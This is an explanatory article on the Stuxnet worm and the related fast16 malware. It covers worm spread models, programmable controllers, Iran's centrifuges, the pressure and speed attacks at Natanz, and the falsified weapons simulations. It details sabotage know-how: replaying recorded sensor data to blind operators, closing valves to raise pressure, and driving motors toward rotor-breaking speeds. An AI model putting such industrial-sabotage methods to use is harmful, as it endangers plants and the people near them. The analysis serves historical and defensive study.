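# Stuxnet: a computer worm with one target and built-in limits on its spread

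## Worms, industrial controllers and uranium centrifuges

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Its makers built it to damage the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010. By that September it had infected about 100,000 computers, according to the security company Symantec, whose researchers Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien analyzed the code in the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Almost none of those computers had anything to do with uranium, and the sabotage code did nothing on them because it acted only on industrial equipment arranged like that of one plant. Worms rarely spread so widely with so narrow an effect, which is why people still study Stuxnet. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the most detailed account of the attack on the plant, the control-system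 consultant Ralph Langner treats it as an American operation, pointing to the officials who described it to David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012.

### Spreading and payload

A worm's code has two parts. One part finds new machines and gets a copy running on them. The other, the payload, does the harm the worm's author intended, such as deleting files or flooding a website with traffic. The payload is optional. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, which broke out in January 2003, carried no malicious payload. Its copies still clogged the networks they travelled over, which put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. Stuxnet did carry a payload, but it lay idle on a great many office computers where the spreading code ran.

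Slammer was an indiscriminate worm, meaning one that spreads to, and acts on, any vulnerable machine it can reach. An infected machine picked numerical internet addresses at random from the roughly 4.3 billion allowed by the addressing scheme of the time, and sent a copy of the worm to each. Most copies reached no computer, or one without the right flaw. A few infected new machines, which then began picking addresses too.

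Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to Code Red, a worm that had attacked Microsoft web servers in the same manner in July 2001. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has already infected, and *K* the number of others that one infected server finds per hour at the start. Then

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

While *a* is small, growth is close to exponential. As *a* nears one, almost every vulnerable server the worm finds already has a copy, and growth stops. A *K* of about 1.8 per hour best fit Code Red's first day. The equation doesn't depend on what a server is for or who owns it, and neither did the worm's search.

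A related quantity, the reproduction number or R, is more useful for asking whether an outbreak will last. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* defines it as the number of further infections to expect from a single infected machine, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between AI agents, uses the same average. *K* counts infections per hour, whereas R counts them over the whole time a machine stays infected. A server that went on finding 1.8 others an hour for ten hours would have an R of 18. If its owner cleaned it after thirty minutes, R would be 0.9. The dividing line is one:

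- With R at 2, 100 infected machines infect 200 more, those infect 400, and the tenth round alone adds 102,400.
- With R at 0.5, 100 infected machines infect 50 more, those infect 25, and the outbreak dies out at about 200 machines in all.

R falls as uninfected machines run out or as owners repair their machines. A worm's author can also write a limit into the code, as Code Red's did: its copies stopped spreading at midnight on the first day they spread widely. A single average also doesn't describe every network well. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* cautions that where machines can reach only certain neighbours, each machine may have its own R. This applies to Stuxnet, which spread over office networks and USB sticks and never guessed at random addresses.

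Half a year before the Slammer worm's outbreak, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it exploited, so administrators who had installed the patch were safe. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has patched it, so administrators have no update to install. Symantec counted four Windows zero-days that Stuxnet used.

Many worms also make infected machines report to a command server, an outside computer through which the worm's authors can send new code. A computer infected with Stuxnet sent its name, its version of Windows and whether it had Siemens's controller software installed. Symantec counted infections by monitoring this traffic from July 2010 onwards. The count leaves out machines that could not reach the internet, which probably included the ones that mattered most to the attackers.

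### Controllers and air gaps

Waterworks, power stations and factories run their motors and valves with programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged industrial computers without a screen or keyboard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic arrangement as a loop. A sensor measures, for example, the pressure in a pipe. The controller compares the reading with a target value and sends a command to a valve, the pressure changes, and the sensor takes the next reading. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes and can run without human involvement.

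An engineer writes the controller's program on an engineering computer, a Windows PC (often a laptop) with the manufacturer's programming software. For the Siemens controllers at Natanz, this software was Step 7. The engineer connects the computer to the controller, loads the program and then disconnects the computer. The controller then runs the program without the computer, possibly for years.

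Operators watch control-room screens that show the state of the machinery as the controller reports it. Langner gives the example of motor speed. The display software reads the speed from the controller's memory instead of querying the device that drives the motor, and the controller's own program has to keep that number up to date. If something suspends the program, the old number stays on the screen and looks normal. NIST's list of incidents that plants may face includes false information sent to operators to hide unauthorised changes.

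All this makes the engineering computer an attractive target, because a Windows worm can infect it and controllers accept new programs from it. Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, sort a plant into levels, with motors and valves at the bottom, controllers above them, and operators' screens and engineering computers above those. The upper levels are much like an office network. The devices further down have slow processors and little memory, and many have no security features because their designers cared about timing and reliability. NIST estimates that they also stay in service for ten to fifteen years, and a plant that runs continuously may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead to install an update.

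Plants have traditionally made up for this with an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection between the protected system and the outside. Against a worm that guesses internet addresses it is a good defence, because no address leads to the machine. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

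An air-gapped plant still needs new programs and settings, and if these do not arrive by cable, someone has to carry them in. Langner argues that contractors were the way into Natanz. Their own security was weaker than the plant's, they worked for other clients too, and their job was to connect laptops and USB sticks to the systems that the air gap protected, with no guard to stop them. Symantec gives a similar account of the last step, in which a USB stick carried the worm to an engineering computer that was never connected to an untrusted network. Both companies reconstructed these events from the code and did not observe them. Specialists hardly dispute that an air gap has limits, however. Makrakis and colleagues and a researcher at the security company ESET both write that it is no "silver bullet". Langner grants that separating networks is worthwhile in itself but objects to recommending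 it as the remedy for attacks like Stuxnet.

An air gap also prevents a worm from receiving instructions from a command server over the internet, so the worm must already contain everything it needs when it crosses the gap. Symantec gives this as the reason Stuxnet's main file contained all the instructions for the sabotage. The code therefore had to identify the right plant without a human to check.

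### The centrifuges and their protection system

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and most reactors, like all uranium bombs, need a larger share of the lighter uranium-235. To raise that share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it inside a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and small fixed tubes draw off two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. According to Barzashka and Oelrich's *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges*, the greatest possible separation grows with the fourth power of the speed of the rotor's wall, so a wall moving 10 per cent faster could in theory separate 46 per cent more. Real machines gain much less, but enough that designers push the speed towards the limit of what the metal can withstand.

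Iran's standard centrifuge at the time was the IR-1, which it developed from Pakistan's P-1 design. The rotor is about 180 centimetres long and 10.5 across, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, and consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three flexible steel sections called bellows. It normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions a minute, or 1,050 a second. Officials told Albright and colleagues that the nominal speed was slightly higher, at 1,064 revolutions a second, and that Iran often ran the machines at 1,007 so that fewer would break. At the nominal speed, the rotor wall moves at about 334 metres a second, and the aluminium fails at roughly 440 to 450.

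A rotor can also break well below its top speed. No one can balance a rotor perfectly, so each turn produces a small sideways pull. A long tube has certain frequencies at which it naturally bends back and forth, like a ruler twanged on the edge of a desk. When the rotor turns at one of these frequencies, called critical speeds, each pull adds to the last and the bending grows. The rotor bows into an arc at the first critical speed and into an S at the second. The IR-1 works above some of its critical speeds, so it has to pass through them whenever it starts up or slows down, and it can break each time. The bellows help by letting the rotor bend and by moving the critical speeds lower, where the forces are smaller. Passing through these speeds quickly also reduces the risk.

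Each centrifuge has its own motor. A frequency converter sets the motor's speed by converting current from the grid to alternating current at the frequency specified by the controller. A controller that sends the wrong frequency can therefore drive a rotor too fast, or slow it down through the critical speeds, without any access to the centrifuge beyond its usual link.

The other weakness is gas pressure. The centrifuges run close to a vacuum, and a slight rise in pressure upsets the flow between them and reduces output. A larger rise packs more gas into the rotor and strains its wall. At room temperature, uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 100 millibars, a tenth of atmospheric pressure. Langner thinks Iran deliberately ran its centrifuges at low pressure to reduce strain on the rotors, which would help explain why they achieved at best half of what the design allowed.

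A single centrifuge separates very little, so plants link many of them into a cascade. At Natanz in this period, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at stage 10. The centrifuges within a stage work in parallel on the same gas. Each stage passes its richer stream to the stage on one side and its poorer stream to the stage on the other. A module at Natanz had 18 cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges.

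Iran's centrifuges were fragile, and the shock from a crashing rotor can wreck others in the same cascade. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10 per cent failed in a year. At that rate, each cascade would lose about one every three weeks, and a module would lose nearly six a week. To keep the cascades running despite these failures, Iran used what Langner calls the cascade protection system. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor, and valves on the three pipes that joined it to its stage. When a machine began to shake, the valves closed and isolated it. Once it had run down, staff could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept enriching.

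If several centrifuges in one stage were shut off before anyone could replace them, the pressure in that stage rose. Iran therefore gave every stage an exhaust valve with a pressure sensor. Above a set pressure, the valve opened and let gas escape into the dump system, a set of pipes and tanks that other plants keep for emergencies. Langner considers the whole arrangement a workaround on top of a workaround, but thinks Iran could not have kept enriching without it.

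Siemens controllers operated both the valves and the motors. One large controller, the S7-417, ran the protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. A smaller model, the S7-315, controlled the 164 motors of a single cascade. Iran never let the Agency's inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify it. Langner inferred the layout from Stuxnet's code, press photographs and frames of Iranian television footage. He acknowledges that some of his identifications of valves in the footage are guesses.

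One of those photographs, from President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, shows a monitoring screen with a dot for every centrifuge in a cascade, green for running and grey for isolated. Two of the dots are grey, but the cascade was still running and Iran released the picture anyway. Staff who routinely saw grey dots had little reason to suspect their controllers when a few more appeared.

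## 2005 to 2009: sabotage code that barely spread

Researchers have recovered two pieces of sabotage software from the years before Stuxnet spread widely. The older one, fast16, falsified the results of computer simulations. Stuxnet 0.5, the earliest known version of Stuxnet, shut valves on the centrifuges at Natanz. Both could copy themselves, but fast16 stayed inside one local network, and Stuxnet 0.5 could infect only computers that had Siemens's Step 7 software.

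### How fast16 falsified simulations

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) recounts that the name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained instructions for NSA operators who found another intruder's software on a computer they had broken into. Some entries on its list marked software as friendly, and others were instructions to pull back. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

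Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the US security company SentinelOne, found the program itself on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. For years he could not work out what it did. According to NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* (2026), the breakthrough came when the company wanted to try AI models on the problem. Vitaly Kamluk, the researcher who was to oversee the trial, first spent two weeks analyzing the code himself so he would know the right answer, then had the models check his work. The two men published their findings in April 2026.

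fast16 has two main parts. A carrier program installs and spreads the software, and a driver, which runs in the core of Windows, does the sabotage. The driver has a build date of 19 July 2005 and the carrier one of 30 August 2005. Programmers can falsify such dates, but here other evidence supports them. The driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, and the simulation programs it altered are from the same period.

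The carrier spread by searching the network for other Windows machines, copying itself to them through Windows file sharing and starting the copy remotely. This required no software flaw, only weak administrator passwords or, as Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) found, the access rights of whoever was logged in. The carrier could hold several spreading modules, which its developers called "wormlets", but it contained only one.

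Two tests limited the copying. The carrier looked for traces of 18 security products and normally did not spread if it found any. It also compared each candidate machine's address with the ranges reserved for private networks and with its own part of the network. This left fast16 with only one organisation's addresses to try, whereas Slammer had billions across the internet. The reproduction number of fast16 may have been well above one on its first day in a building, but it had to fall to zero once every suitable machine had a copy.

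SentinelOne thinks the copying was meant to protect the deception. An engineer who doubts a result can run the same calculation on a second computer. If fast16 had infected only the first one, the two answers would have differed and revealed the tampering. With the driver on both, the second computer produced the same false result. The worm therefore had to reach every machine on which someone might check the calculation, but didn't need to spread further.

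The driver altered programs in memory as Windows read them from the disk. It searched only programs built with Intel's compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, and used 101 rules to find particular sequences of instructions. To identify the intended targets, SentinelOne ran the rules over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, an American program for modelling crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings, and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water.

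Kamluk found the list alarming, because errors in such software could end up in real bridges and cars. A few days later, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (April 2026) described how the injected code falsified results, without knowing what was being simulated. The code left the simulation's value unchanged below one threshold, substituted a fixed value above a second, and followed a straight line between the two. The settings included the numbers 60 and 48 and a reference value of 19, all in the same unknown unit. Reversemode guessed that the target was a simulation of how some material behaves under stress, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

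Symantec did so within weeks. It confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program. The values whose unit had been unknown were densities. Symantec's list of end points includes both 60 and 48 grams per cubic centimetre, and 19 is roughly the density of uranium under ordinary conditions.

In LS-DYNA, the code changed a result only if the engineer had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. A certain quantity in the simulation also had to reach five times its initial value, and the simulated material had to reach a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

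No metal is that dense under ordinary conditions. In an implosion bomb, high explosives squeeze a uranium core until it can sustain a chain reaction, and according to Symantec, uranium reaches 30 g/cm³ only under such a shock. Materials in a simulated car crash stay far below that density, so an engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA on a routine problem would have got the right answer and had no reason to distrust the software when using it to simulate a bomb.

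From that density upwards, the code lowered the pressure that the program calculated. In the routine for LS-DYNA, the share of the true pressure that remained, *s*, fell in a straight line as the density *d* rose:

s = 1 − 0.99 · (d − 30) / 30

The program would report about 90 per cent of the true pressure at a density of 33, about half at 45, and one per cent at 60. The point at 60 only set the slope of the line, and the simulation did not have to reach it. The settings for AUTODYN varied by version, with lines ending at between 8 and 42 per cent of the true value. Another, cruder routine cut values to a tenth at once.

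It is less clear what the engineers saw. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by the journalist Kim Zetter, says that the pressure came out too low and the engineers concluded that their design had failed. The physicist David Albright told her that a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent would not have looked unusual. Engineers might then have added explosive or reworked their mathematics to solve a problem that didn't exist. He doubts that the false numbers were ever used in a real device, and thinks the sabotage wasted the programme's time and lowered morale.

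Symantec's own test complicates this. When its researchers modelled a compression to 33, the altered program showed the material as more compressed than it should have been, which looks more like a false success than a false failure. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw a false success, a false failure or only odd results. It also notes that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the code changed one quantity but not the others that depend on it.

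The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation programs, so a routine software update could disable the code. The attackers appear to have added a group for an older build after one for a newer build, which may mean that some engineers had noticed a problem. Symantec suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to a previous version, and that the attackers then added rules for that version. If so, the attackers had to learn each time which version was in use.

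### The case for Iran as the target

Symantec's analysis gives good reason to think that fast16 targeted simulations of nuclear weapons, but nothing in the code identifies whose they were. The case that they were Iran's rests on the software, the timing and other events of those years.

According to Albright, academic publications show that both programs were in use in Iran at the time. SentinelOne cites reports linking Iran's use of LS-DYNA to Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Section T forbids Iran to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers, according to a review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), which Albright heads. The review argues that many recent Iranian studies disregard the ban. Those studies came long after 2005, so they provide little evidence of what software Iranian engineers were using when someone built fast16.

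The timing partly fits. Iran had suspended its enrichment work in November 2004 and announced in early August 2005, a few weeks before the carrier's build date, that it was withdrawing from the arrangement. A 2007 American intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003, but Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had revived it in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. That would have made the simulations more important to Iran and more attractive to a saboteur.

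Albright is confident that Iran was the target but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Guerrero-Saade also mentions North Korea, but favours Iran because he has never heard of sabotage of this kind against any other target in that era. That is a weak argument, because fast16 escaped notice for so long.

There is less evidence about who wrote fast16. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew of it and wanted its operators to leave it alone, which suggests that the NSA or an ally wrote it. SentinelOne also found marks from an old Unix version-control system. These are rare in Windows software of 2005, and the company associates them with government or military engineers. NPR asked the NSA, the CIA and the Israeli military whether fast16 was theirs. The American agencies provided no information, and the Israeli military did not reply.

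*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (April 2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats fast16 as an American operation. It praises the quality of SentinelOne's code analysis but objects to the chronology and to the motive for publishing.

SentinelOne presented fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is true only if one compares the year fast16 was built with the year Stuxnet was discovered. Antiy replies that preparations for Stuxnet also go back to 2005 and that the first known attack took place in 2008. Antiy is right that the gap is much smaller, though fast16 still came first. Zetter puts the difference in development at about a year and regards the two programs as contemporaries.

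Antiy accuses SentinelOne of publishing in April 2026 to intimidate Iran, whose negotiations with the United States were close to collapse. It cites the company's contracts with the US government and officials who have moved between the company and the government. This evidence is circumstantial, and according to NPR the analysis succeeded only that year, which is a more ordinary explanation for the date. Guerrero-Saade told NPR that he contacted US and Israeli intelligence before publishing and met no resistance, which is evidence of a friendly relationship but little evidence that they commissioned the work.

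The routines that Symantec examined could reduce a value by up to 99 per cent, and did so only in simulated explosions. This contradicts part of Antiy's description, which was written before Symantec had identified the simulations. Antiy expected tiny errors, often beyond the fifth significant digit, that might one day bring down a bridge or a dam.

### Stuxnet 0.5 and its project files

In November 2007, someone uploaded a file to VirusTotal that no antivirus company understood at the time. Symantec later recognised it as an early version of Stuxnet, and McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues described how it worked in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013). The attackers registered its four command servers in November 2005 and gave them all the same front page, for an invented internet advertising agency. Most of the build dates in the code point to 2001, but McDonald and colleagues consider those dates unreliable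 and take the server registration as a sign that the project was under way by 2005.

Stuxnet 0.5 copied itself only through Step 7 project files, where engineers keep the programs and settings for a plant's controllers. When someone plugged a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm added itself to any project archives on the stick. It also added itself to archives on the computer's own disk, which an engineer might later email to a colleague. If someone opened one of these projects in Step 7 on another computer, the worm infected that computer too. To spread this way, it exploited a flaw in Siemens's software and none in Windows.

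This version of the worm could not infect a computer without Step 7. That confined it to the computers of people who program Siemens controllers and exchange files with each other, and it spread only when one of them opened an infected project. This suited attackers who wanted to reach a plant that outside contractors visited. The worm was also hard to notice. Langner writes that the infected file looked like a legitimate Step 7 project, or at worst a pirated one, and that its only oddity was a missing copyright notice.

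The code was also programmed to stop contacting its command servers after 11 January 2009 and to stop spreading after 4 July 2009. On 22 June 2009, twelve days before the second date, the attackers built the next version that researchers have recovered.

Even while the worm was still contacting its servers, the attackers could send it new code but could not direct it in detail. Infected computers on the same network also passed updates to each other, so a single USB stick with a newer version could update every infected machine on an air-gapped network.

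### The pressure attack

Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the cascade protection system, which kept enrichment going when centrifuges failed. It delivered its payload only to the S7-417 controller, which ran this system for up to six cascades.

The target check used the labels that engineers give to valves and sensors in a Step 7 project. Each label had to contain a code for the type of device, a module number from A21 to A28, an identifier for one of 18 cascades and a device number. McDonald and colleagues give the example PVA21-8-160, the label for a valve at centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. The numbers had to match the layout at Natanz, including the maximum number of centrifuges in each stage. The check allowed for differences in punctuation and for three ways of numbering the centrifuges. It then rated each cascade by its equipment and picked the six highest-rated. The code repeated this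 procedure whenever an engineer loaded a new program into the controller.

Once on the controller, the malicious code sat between the plant's own program and the equipment. At first it passed all signals through unchanged. The attack then ran in this order:

1. The code waited for the plant to settle into a routine, which could take about 30 days. Every cascade had to have been running for at least three days or be shut down. One of them had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves, which control the flow into and out of stages, had to have opened in the past two days, but none could have moved during the latest 300 readings. Most pressures had to be in the expected range.
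2. It recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds and then replayed them in a loop. The plant's own program kept running, but it received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer had any effect. Alarms and control-room screens relied on the same false data.
3. It closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade. All 24 centrifuges in stage 10, where fresh gas enters, stayed open. Every centrifuge in the two stages at each end was shut off, which blocked the way out for both enriched and depleted gas. In the other stages the code closed between 50 and 83 per cent, starting from a random centrifuge. Gas kept flowing in, could not leave, and built up in the 54 centrifuges that were still connected.
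4. It waited for the pressure near stage 10 to pass five times the expected value, or for a time limit to expire. The longest limit was 2 hours and 3 minutes, enough to replay the same 21 seconds about 350 times.
5. It opened most of the auxiliary valves, blocked any changes for several more minutes, reset itself and went back to waiting.

The exhaust valves could have spoiled the attack by letting the gas escape. Small separate controllers operated them. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malicious code changed the calibration of their pressure sensors so that the controllers would treat any pressure as normal and keep the valves closed.

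McDonald and colleagues think the fivefold pressure was the intended result. They write that it could significantly damage the enrichment system and might even turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to stop before the gas solidified, because that would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers who examined the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers could have caused this destruction by simply leaving the valves shut, but the code monitored the pressure closely, and probably the vibration sensors too, and broke off the attack. He thinks each run was meant to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

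Langner's reading fits the code better. After each attack the code returned to the first step and waited for another steady period, which makes sense only if the attackers expected the cascades to be working a month later. Rotors that failed in the meantime would have added to the breakages Iran was already used to. It is unknown whether the attack broke any rotors, and neither Langner nor McDonald and colleagues claim to know if it succeeded.

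The design was so exact that a small oversight or a change at the plant could have left it with no effect, and Langner calls it over-engineered for that reason. At worst, the malicious code could have crashed the controller's program and led Iranian engineers to find it. The check accepted a hyphen in place of a space, but not a cascade of a different size. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the attack useless. Langner thinks the attackers must have expected this. They could adapt the code only by getting a new version into the plant, much as fast16's developers had to write new rules for each build of the simulation software.

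### Who is held responsible

Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially acknowledged a role, and in 2026 NPR still described their role as "widely reported". The best-known account, published by Sanger in 2012, relied on anonymous officials. It gave the operation's code name as Olympic Games and described a programme that began under President George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama.

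Zetter reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 showed the sabotage could work, and that Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. She writes that the developers updated the code that May and that it reached machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. These dates fit Symantec's findings that the attackers registered the servers shortly before the reported test and that someone uploaded the code to VirusTotal in the same autumn as the reported installation.

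The code also shows how well the attackers knew Natanz, down to the names of its modules and the behaviour of individual valves. Few organisations could have gathered such knowledge, but the code doesn't reveal which of them did. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 is partly based on the same code as a program called Flamer, while later versions are based mainly on a different code base, and they infer that different developers were involved. This would fit a joint operation, but it would also fit two teams working for one government.

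Because the worm barely spread, someone had to bring it into the air-gapped plant. Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed it. Antiy, citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant among others, writes that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD bribed maintenance engineers for Siemens control systems, who brought the code in on USB devices. In 2019 de Volkskrant described an Iranian engineer whom the AIVD had recruited, but in 2024 it identified a Dutch engineer instead and reported that the code had entered with water pumps. Specialists objected that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. The accounts all give the Dutch service a part in the delivery, but they differ on who the agent was and how he did it.

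Langner's analysis predates all these reports about an agent but is consistent with there having been one. He concluded from the code that someone had either installed the first version directly on a victim's machine, most likely an engineer's laptop, or passed on an infected project on a USB stick. The 2009 version could spread to computers without Step 7. Langner thought this suggested that the attackers had lost their direct access to the machines of authorised staff, or that they could not reach the people who ran their new target, the system that set the centrifuges' speed.

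## 2009 to 2010: how Stuxnet recognised its target and what it did there

Because the June 2009 version of Stuxnet no longer needed Step 7 to spread, most of its copies were bound to end up on computers far from any centrifuge. Its new payload changed the speed of the motors instead of manipulating the valves. Before doing so, the code ran five checks for its target, four on the infected Windows computer and the fifth on the controller.

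### The target checks

The worm first looked for Step 7, and on a computer without it, the payload did nothing. An infected office PC still passed on copies of the worm and, if it could reach the internet, reported to the command servers. Its user lost no data and, because the worm hid its files, was unlikely to notice the infection.

According to Symantec, the worm replaced a library file on computers with Step 7 that handles all traffic between the software and a controller. The original file offers 109 functions. The replacement passed calls to 93 of them to the original file and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read, write and list the parts of a controller's program. As a result, everything an engineer sent to a controller or saw of it passed through the attackers' code.

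Every 15 minutes, that code tested the controllers it had identified. It accepted only one model, the S7-315-2. Albright and colleagues describe this processor as widely owned, so many factories would still have passed this check. The code also required a CP 342-5 communications module, which connects the controller to Profibus, a shared cable for short messages to and from motors, valves and sensors. This excluded factories that linked their equipment to the controller in another way.

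The check on frequency converters was much narrower. The industry body behind Profibus assigns a number to each type of device, and a controller's configuration lists the numbers of the devices attached to it. The code counted two of these numbers, one for a converter from Vacon, a Finnish manufacturer, and one for a converter from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran. The two numbers had to appear at least 33 times in total. Which make was more common determined which of two nearly identical versions of the payload the code put on the controller.

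A cement plant with an infected engineering computer might well have used the right controller, and even the right module, for its fans and conveyors. But the worm put the speed attack on that controller only if at least 33 converters of those two makes were attached to it. Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010) reports that Siemens heard of 15 infected plants between mid-July and late August 2010, about a third of them in Germany, and knew of no effect on production at any of them. In SC Media's *Stuxnet should serve as wake up call, say experts*, a Siemens spokesman said that most of these plants escaped because the malware did not find the pattern it was searching for. He also said that no industrial plant in Iran had reported an infection, so the 15 cases don't include the intended target.

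The fifth check was on speed. Once a minute, the code on the controller counted the converters that reported a frequency between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), which for these motors means 48,420 to 72,600 revolutions a minute. Ordinary factory motors run at or near the frequency of the electricity grid, 50 or 60 hertz. If our cement plant had owned 33 Vacon converters, its controller would have carried the attackers' code, but its fans would have run too slowly to be counted and the attack would never have begun.

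The count had to reach 2,299,104. It started at 1,187,136 and could rise by at most 60 a minute, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so the shortest possible wait was

days = (2,299,104 − starting value) / (60 · 1,440)

At the maximum rate of 60 counts a minute, the wait before the first attack is 12.9 days. The counter then went back to zero, which makes each later wait 26.6 days. The code ignored anything above 60 a minute, so extra converters could not shorten the wait, though having fewer could lengthen it. If a controller had only the minimum of 33 converters, each adding one to the count every minute, the first wait would have lasted about 23 days.

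The long count kept Stuxnet from attacking a test bench where someone ran fast motors for an afternoon. It also put almost two weeks between the infection and the first damage, which would have made it harder for engineers to connect the two.

The worm was less selective with the larger S7-417 controllers. It still contained a disabled version of the code for the earlier pressure attack. According to Symantec's step-by-step account, it copied this code onto an S7-417 when an engineer updated the controller's program, without checking for particular equipment. The copied code never ran, but the worm could also change three bytes in a data block with a certain number. Symantec says this could have disrupted a controller at an unrelated plant that used a block with that number for its own purposes, but gives no example of this happening.

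### The speed attack

Once the counter was full, the code waited another two hours and then took over the converters. It suspended the plant's own control program, raised the maximum frequency stored in each converter to 1,410 hertz, and set the motors to run at that maximum in whichever direction they were already turning. After 15 minutes, normal operation resumed for about 27 days.

The next attack lowered the speed instead and took 50 minutes. The code set the maximum to 2 hertz, close to a standstill, and then to 1,064 hertz, the normal speed of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. After another 27 days the code raised the speed again, and it continued to alternate between the two attacks. A controller would have gone through at most 14 attacks in its first year, lasting less than eight hours in total.

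These frequencies come from the version for Vacon converters. Symantec considers the version for the Iranian converters functionally equivalent, though analysts had not fully deciphered its commands by the end of 2010.

| Frequency | Role | Revolutions a minute | Speed of the IR-1's rotor wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | commanded in the slow-down attack | 120 | under 1 m/s |
| 807 Hz | lowest speed the check accepted | 48,420 | 254 m/s |
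| 1,007 Hz | speed at which Iran often ran the IR-1 | 60,420 | 316 m/s |
| 1,064 Hz | nominal speed, restored after the slow-down | 63,840 | 334 m/s |
| 1,210 Hz | highest speed the check accepted | 72,600 | 380 m/s |
| 1,410 Hz | commanded in the speed-up attack | 84,600 | 443 m/s |

At 1,410 hertz, the rotor wall moves about as fast as its aluminium can withstand. Stress in the wall grows with the square of its speed, so a rotor turning a third faster than normal is under about three quarters more stress.

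The rotors probably never reached 1,410 hertz. Albright and colleagues found that the code set the Vacon converters to speed up by only 0.3525 hertz per second. Fifteen minutes at that rate adds 317 hertz, which would have taken a centrifuge from the nominal speed to 1,381 hertz, or from the 1,007 hertz Iran often used to 1,324. Reaching 1,410 would have taken between one and a half and four minutes longer. The attackers set both the rate and the time limit in their code, so they could easily have worked out that the attack would fall short. Many rotors may still have broken, because, as Albright and colleagues point out, even these lower speeds could take a rotor to a frequency at which it bends.

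The slow-down attack relied on the IR-1's critical speeds, each of which a rotor passes twice if it slows almost to a stop and speeds up again. Two estimates of how far the centrifuges slowed differ, and neither is based on a test with a real IR-1. Langner thinks the centrifuges came nearly to a stop, with the converters braking them smoothly as in an ordinary shutdown. Albright and colleagues thought in 2010 that the machines might slow so gradually that they lost less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. In that case they would still have been turning more than 800 times a second and might not have crossed any critical speed.

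Slowing down carries another danger, because a rotor that runs down with uranium gas still inside can become unbalanced and crash, as Albright and Stricker (2010) explain in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. Enrichment plants are therefore built to empty their centrifuges quickly when something goes wrong. Symantec told Albright and Stricker that it had found nothing in Stuxnet to prevent this.

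Langner sees the same restraint in the attackers' handling of the cascade protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges. They could have disabled it during the speed attack with a small piece of the code they had already written for the pressure attack, but they didn't. He concludes that they were not trying to wreck whole cascades at once. Albright and colleagues had similarly argued that if the attackers had expected the speed-up to destroy everything, they would hardly have needed a slow-down a month later. Both arguments are persuasive, and the slow rate of acceleration supports them. Still, the attackers drove aluminium rotors to within a few per cent of their breaking point and must have expected to lose some each time.

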